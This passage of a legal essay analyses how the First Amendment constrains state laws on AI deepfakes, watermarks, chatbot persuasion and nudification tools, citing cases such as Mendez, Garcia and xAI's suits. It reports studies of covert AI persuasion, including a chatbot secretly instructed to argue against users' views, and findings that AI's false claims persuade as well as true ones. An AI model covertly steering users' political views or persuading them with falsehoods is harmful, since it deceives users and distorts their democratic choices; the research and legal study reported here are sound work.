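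False marks are a more serious legal problem than missing ones. The committee's analysis describes how someone can feed a real video into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark. A campaign could do this to discredit a genuine recording of its candidate. In *CTIA*, the court recognized that a statement can be literally true and still too misleading to count as factual under *Zauderer*, and "altered by AI" on an authentic recording might be an example. The exemption for minor edits reduces but does not remove the problem. The planned marks for cameras may help more, because a genuine recording could then carry proof of its origin.

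### A visible notice on a political video

A visible notice is much harder to defend than a hidden mark, even when the law puts the duty on a company. If a state required every AI video generator to print "made with AI" across its output, the duty would fall only on the toolmaker. But the words would appear in a satirist's joke or a campaign's ad, and the satirist would have to edit the video to remove them. A judge who followed Mendez would see a compelled label on political speech and ask whether the state could have used a hidden mark instead, which California's own law would show is possible.

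The optional label in the original SB 942 avoided that objection because users decided whether to add it. That choice also made the label a weak transparency measure, since nobody who wants to deceive voters would add it.

California may yet face a lawsuit over the duties it places on online platforms. According to the committee's analysis, the state plans to mark AI content as fake and much real content as real, and to display those labels prominently online. From January 2027, platforms must look for provenance data, and displaying it would put a notice beside political posts. Mendez held that Section 230 barred AB 2655's labeling duty, and a platform such as Rumble could raise the same objection here, along with its First Amendment claim to control its own pages.

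California can defend its newer law more easily than AB 2655, which required a platform to decide whether a video would deceive a reasonable person and hurt a candidate. Under the newer law, the platform passes on data already in the file, without judging whether the content is true. The legal risk would be smaller still if the platform showed the data only to viewers who clicked to see it. But Section 230 makes no exception for labels that are easy to apply, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2655 may settle much of the question before anyone sues over the newer law.

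## From deepfakes to AI-generated persuasion

AI can change votes without deepfakes. A chatbot can argue with a voter for 15 minutes, citing facts that may be true, and a campaign can run thousands of those conversations at once. The deepfake rulings mostly apply to laws against this kind of persuasion too, and they make such laws harder to defend. Judges Mendez, Park and Watters all ruled against statutes aimed at convincing false depictions. An argument for or against a tax has much stronger First Amendment protection than a forged confession, and a candidate cannot sue for defamation just because an argument persuaded voters.

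States have two new arguments. AI may persuade better than the human speakers the old rules assumed, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's words are anyone's speech.

### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence of AI's skill at persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

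| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

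The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it match the debaters' length and speed, which left it tied with the coached group. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved.

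In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation effect had disappeared after about four and a half months.

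### Persuasion with false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an automated fact-check on the conversations. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

This finding helps a state by challenging the assumption behind counterspeech. In *Alvarez*, Justice Kennedy pointed out that the press had exposed a public lie. When a chatbot misleads one voter in a private conversation, no opponent sees the claim and nobody can answer it. But the finding supports only a law against false claims, and because true claims persuade about as well, such a law would leave most of the AI's advantage intact.

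### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers paid people to have those conversations. In ordinary use, someone has to raise politics first. In May 2025, when Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball, the public noticed quickly.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first kept the ordinary chatbot. For the second, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The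 third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

The covert version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a ballot vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

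The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. People who had more conversations that mentioned basic income were not more persuaded. Users were slightly more likely to call the covert chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

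The study may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's standing instructions, kept them deliberately mild, and did not train the model to be persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study. But the researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, so a covert effort in a well-publicized race would probably have a smaller effect. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

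The two studies create a problem for legislators because the persuasion that clearly works is open argument, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Hidden persuasion is easier to condemn, but there is much less evidence that it changes minds.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

None of the judges in the deepfake cases had to decide whether AI output is speech, because a person had made or shared each video. Mendez did not think Kohls's parody deserved less protection because software had cloned the voice. A campaign that uses AI to write a message and then sends it is in the same position as Kohls.

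The First Amendment question is harder when a chatbot talks to someone directly. It arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, let most of them proceed.

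Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) She relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett wrote that an owner's choice to exclude a message is expressive even when an algorithm carries it out, but suggested that the answer might differ if the owner leaves the judgment to an AI. Conway thought the chatbot was closer to the second situation, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech "at this stage".

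She only declined to dismiss the case early and did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that she put off the question. She also let the product liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages. They could not proceed over the ideas the app expressed, and ideas are what a law against political persuasion would regulate.

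Later cases have not settled the matter. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in May 2025, a Georgia state judge rejected a defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer. The judge applied the ordinary defamation tests and found that nobody could reasonably have taken the answer as fact in that context, which included accuracy warnings. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026), in *AI Litigation Roundup*, caution that the ruling is narrow because the person who received the answer knew it was false. They also report that Character.AI and Google have settled several suits over harm to users since January 2026. Such settlements keep appeals courts from ruling on the speech question.

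### Whose speech it would be

Even if the output is speech, a court must decide whose rights a law restricts. A chatbot has none, as Conway noted. The user who writes the prompt may be the speaker, as Kohls was. The developer also has a claim, at least when it tells the system what position to take. A person who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure has an interest in hearing the answer, even if no one intended its exact words.

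Under Barrett's reasoning, a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favor a candidate has a better claim to be speaking than a company whose chatbot accidentally expresses a political opinion, because the first company deliberately chose its message. The conduct that worries people most may therefore have the most protection. No court has considered this situation, so this conclusion is an inference from her opinion, which no other justice joined.

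### Minnesota's ban on tools that make nude images

Minnesota has tried to avoid the speech question by regulating the tools used to make fake intimate images. Its 2026 law bars website operators, developers and others from letting people create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Victims had told legislators that a man they trusted used such a tool on them and dozens of other women. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the bill.

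xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, first on July 31 and again on September 4, on the ground that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. A company that truly feared such harm, he reasoned, would not have waited almost three months to sue. He also wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reported. Franson had lost her request against Minnesota's election deepfake law for the same reason, and the state cited her case.

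The law was in force only briefly before the Eighth Circuit put it on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may have thought xAI's speech claim was strong, or only that three months is a much shorter delay than Franson's sixteen. Neither court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

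The state's argument on that question matters for persuasion laws. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that xAI supplies a tool and that only its users speak. It also argued that xAI cannot assert the rights of users who want such images, because xAI says it forbids those images. On this view, the law regulates what a product can do, much as a state might regulate lock picks, so it is content-neutral and needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

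The difficulty is that the law defines the banned function by what the resulting picture shows. According to Gizmodo, xAI claims that an AI image of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers could be illegal because the law's definition covers the inner thigh and buttocks. Minnesota answers that the law applies regardless of the idea an image expresses.

The state may not need to win that argument. In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, because of the harm to the person shown. An election law has no similar defense to fall back on. Officials would have to read what a chatbot writes to tell whether it is performing the function of "political persuasion," and the law does not recognize changing someone's mind by argument as an injury.

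### Colorado and the federal effort to override state AI laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used in important decisions. In 2026 xAI challenged it as unconstitutional. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and within days the parties agreed to suspend enforcement, according to Ryan and colleagues. In May the legislature replaced the law's risk-management duties with narrower rules on notice and disclosure. The dispute does not appear to have produced any ruling on free speech, so it is a political precedent, in which a state changed its law after a company and the federal government opposed it.

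The department's intervention fits a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. The December 2025 presidential order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make AI models alter truthful output or force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An order cannot cancel a state statute, however. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override.

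Most election deepfake laws don't fit this campaign well, because they punish the person who spreads a fake and don't tell developers how to build models. Minnesota's law refers only to "technical means", not AI, so it might well survive if Congress overrode state regulation of AI. New Mexico's label rule would be more exposed because it depends on the use of AI. Duties on developers, such as California's hidden watermark requirement, are the most likely targets. These predictions are inferences, and the outcome would depend on how Congress defined the laws it was overriding and whether it exempted elections.

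### Whether machine persuasion needs new rules

The law professor Peter Salib has argued that AI output is not protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user is communicating a particular message through it. In its brief, Minnesota makes a more modest argument for a similar result, calling the product a tool.

The fact-check by Hackenburg and colleagues also casts doubt on the assumption in First Amendment law that listeners can compare claims and reject bad ones. The researchers did not propose changing constitutional law, but they think accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy AI. They warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in the companies that control the models, which could then choose the positions the models argue for.

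Free speech advocates think the existing rules are adequate. FIRE, a group that litigates free speech cases, filed a brief in *Garcia* arguing that Conway had departed from a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technology. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by AEI, a conservative think tank, also criticized her decision. The best short objection is Eugene Volokh's, in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. He argues that if chatbot output were not speech, Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing criticism of its governor.

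That example is very hard to answer from Salib's position. Even if no human chose the words, a state that suppresses one side of a political argument is controlling what voters can read. The example is a weaker objection to a rule that applies to every viewpoint and concerns only how a machine presents itself.

The Supreme Court has also been unreceptive to arguments that a new medium is too powerful for the old rules. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, California argued that video games deserved less protection because players take part in the violence. The Court replied that readers have always taken part in stories, and that basic free speech principles do not change with the medium. A state would need to persuade the justices that a chatbot is different in kind, and arguing that it is more persuasive comes close to the argument they rejected. The predictions below therefore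 apply the current rules to four laws. No court has ruled on any of these laws in the form described, so each prediction is an inference.

### A duty on chatbots to say they are AI

A California law in effect since 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, unless the bot discloses what it is. No court appears to have decided whether the law is constitutional.

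Courts will probably uphold a short disclosure rule. For a company's own chatbot, "you are talking to an AI" is a plain fact about a product, which suits *Zauderer* review better than most of the disclosures courts have upheld. For a campaign's bot that texts voters, the disclosure concerns the speaker rather than the argument, and the Supreme Court left open the possibility of requiring such disclosures in *Riley*. The rule also lets the operator stay anonymous, which reduces the conflict with *McIntyre*.

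As with deepfake laws, a disclosure rule for bots needs careful drafting. A rule that interrupted an obviously fictional character every few lines would invite the objection Mendez raised about jokes, so the duty should apply only where a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human. States should also avoid defending the rule as protection against persuasion, because labels did not make AI-written policy messages less persuasive in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. They could more safely argue that people are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person.

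### A ban on false statements about how to vote

False information about voting, such as a wrong polling date, is the best candidate for an outright ban. A polling date is easy to check, the harm is a lost vote, and a narrow law doesn't require a judge to assess anyone's political opinion. Mendez suggested a law like this. It would probably survive a court challenge if it required that the speaker know the statement is false and intend to stop someone from voting, but this inference is tentative because the Eighth Circuit recently exempted a conservative group from Minnesota's version.

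AI complicates the knowledge requirement. Someone who instructs a thousand bots to text the wrong election date is as guilty as someone who sends the texts by hand. But a chatbot that gives a voter an outdated registration deadline has no intent, and its developer may not know about the mistake. A legislature could drop the knowledge requirement, but the law would then punish honest mistakes about elections, and companies would probably make their chatbots refuse to answer questions about voting. A better rule might require a company to correct a specific error soon after election officials report it. A court might still strike down that rule because it is content-based, but it would at least apply only to companies that knew of the error.

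### A ban on covert political persuasion by an AI system

Suppose a state barred companies from instructing a chatbot to promote a candidate or policy without telling users. Supporters could fairly argue that people treat an assistant as neutral, unlike a campaign ad. The law would also probably avoid the Section 230 problem that defeated AB 2655, because a chatbot generates its own replies instead of carrying someone else's posts.

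A ban on undisclosed political slant in chatbot answers would probably fail. It would apply only to political messages, so it would be content-based, and it would punish true statements as well as false ones. Newspapers slant their coverage without announcing it, and *Moody* treats a platform's choices about political content as expression. Officials would have to decide which answers were slanted, a power that any governing party could abuse. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found would also weaken the state's case. They suggest that outsiders could detect such campaigns by auditing a chatbot's answers, which would be less restrictive than a ban.

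Existing consumer protection law offers a narrower option. A company that advertises a politically neutral assistant while secretly instructing it to favor one party has made a false claim about its product, and false advertising has little First Amendment protection. This approach would not apply to a company that never promised neutrality.

A state could also require companies to publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots. Such a rule is closer to requiring companies to post their existing terms of service, which the Ninth Circuit seemed to accept in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, than to making a company report its own political bias. But companies would object that their instructions are trade secrets, much as xAI has objected to publishing its training data. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely than a ban to survive a court challenge, but its outcome is much harder to predict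 than that of a rule requiring bots to identify themselves.

### A limit on personalized political targeting

A state might instead bar campaigns from using personal data to tailor AI messages to individual voters. The European Union has restricted the use of personal data to target online political ads since October 2025, but European law gives governments more room to regulate political advertising than U.S. law does.

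The main American obstacle to limiting the use of data for persuasion is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing without the doctors' consent. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it restricted particular speakers and a particular use of the records while leaving them available for other purposes. A rule that limited data use only for political messages would have the same defect and would restrict more strongly protected speech, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny and reject it.

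The evidence that targeting makes political messages much more persuasive is also limited. Velez and colleagues note that existing research suggests targeted messages have only modest effects. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied, which it could do without knowing anything about the voter.

A general privacy law has a better chance of being upheld. If a state required consent before any company sold sensitive data, such as a person's religion or health, the rule would limit political targeting without singling out campaigns. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court suggested that a broader and more coherent privacy law would have presented a different case. Such a law would not stop a campaign from using what voters tell its own chatbot, unless the legislature also required consent for that.
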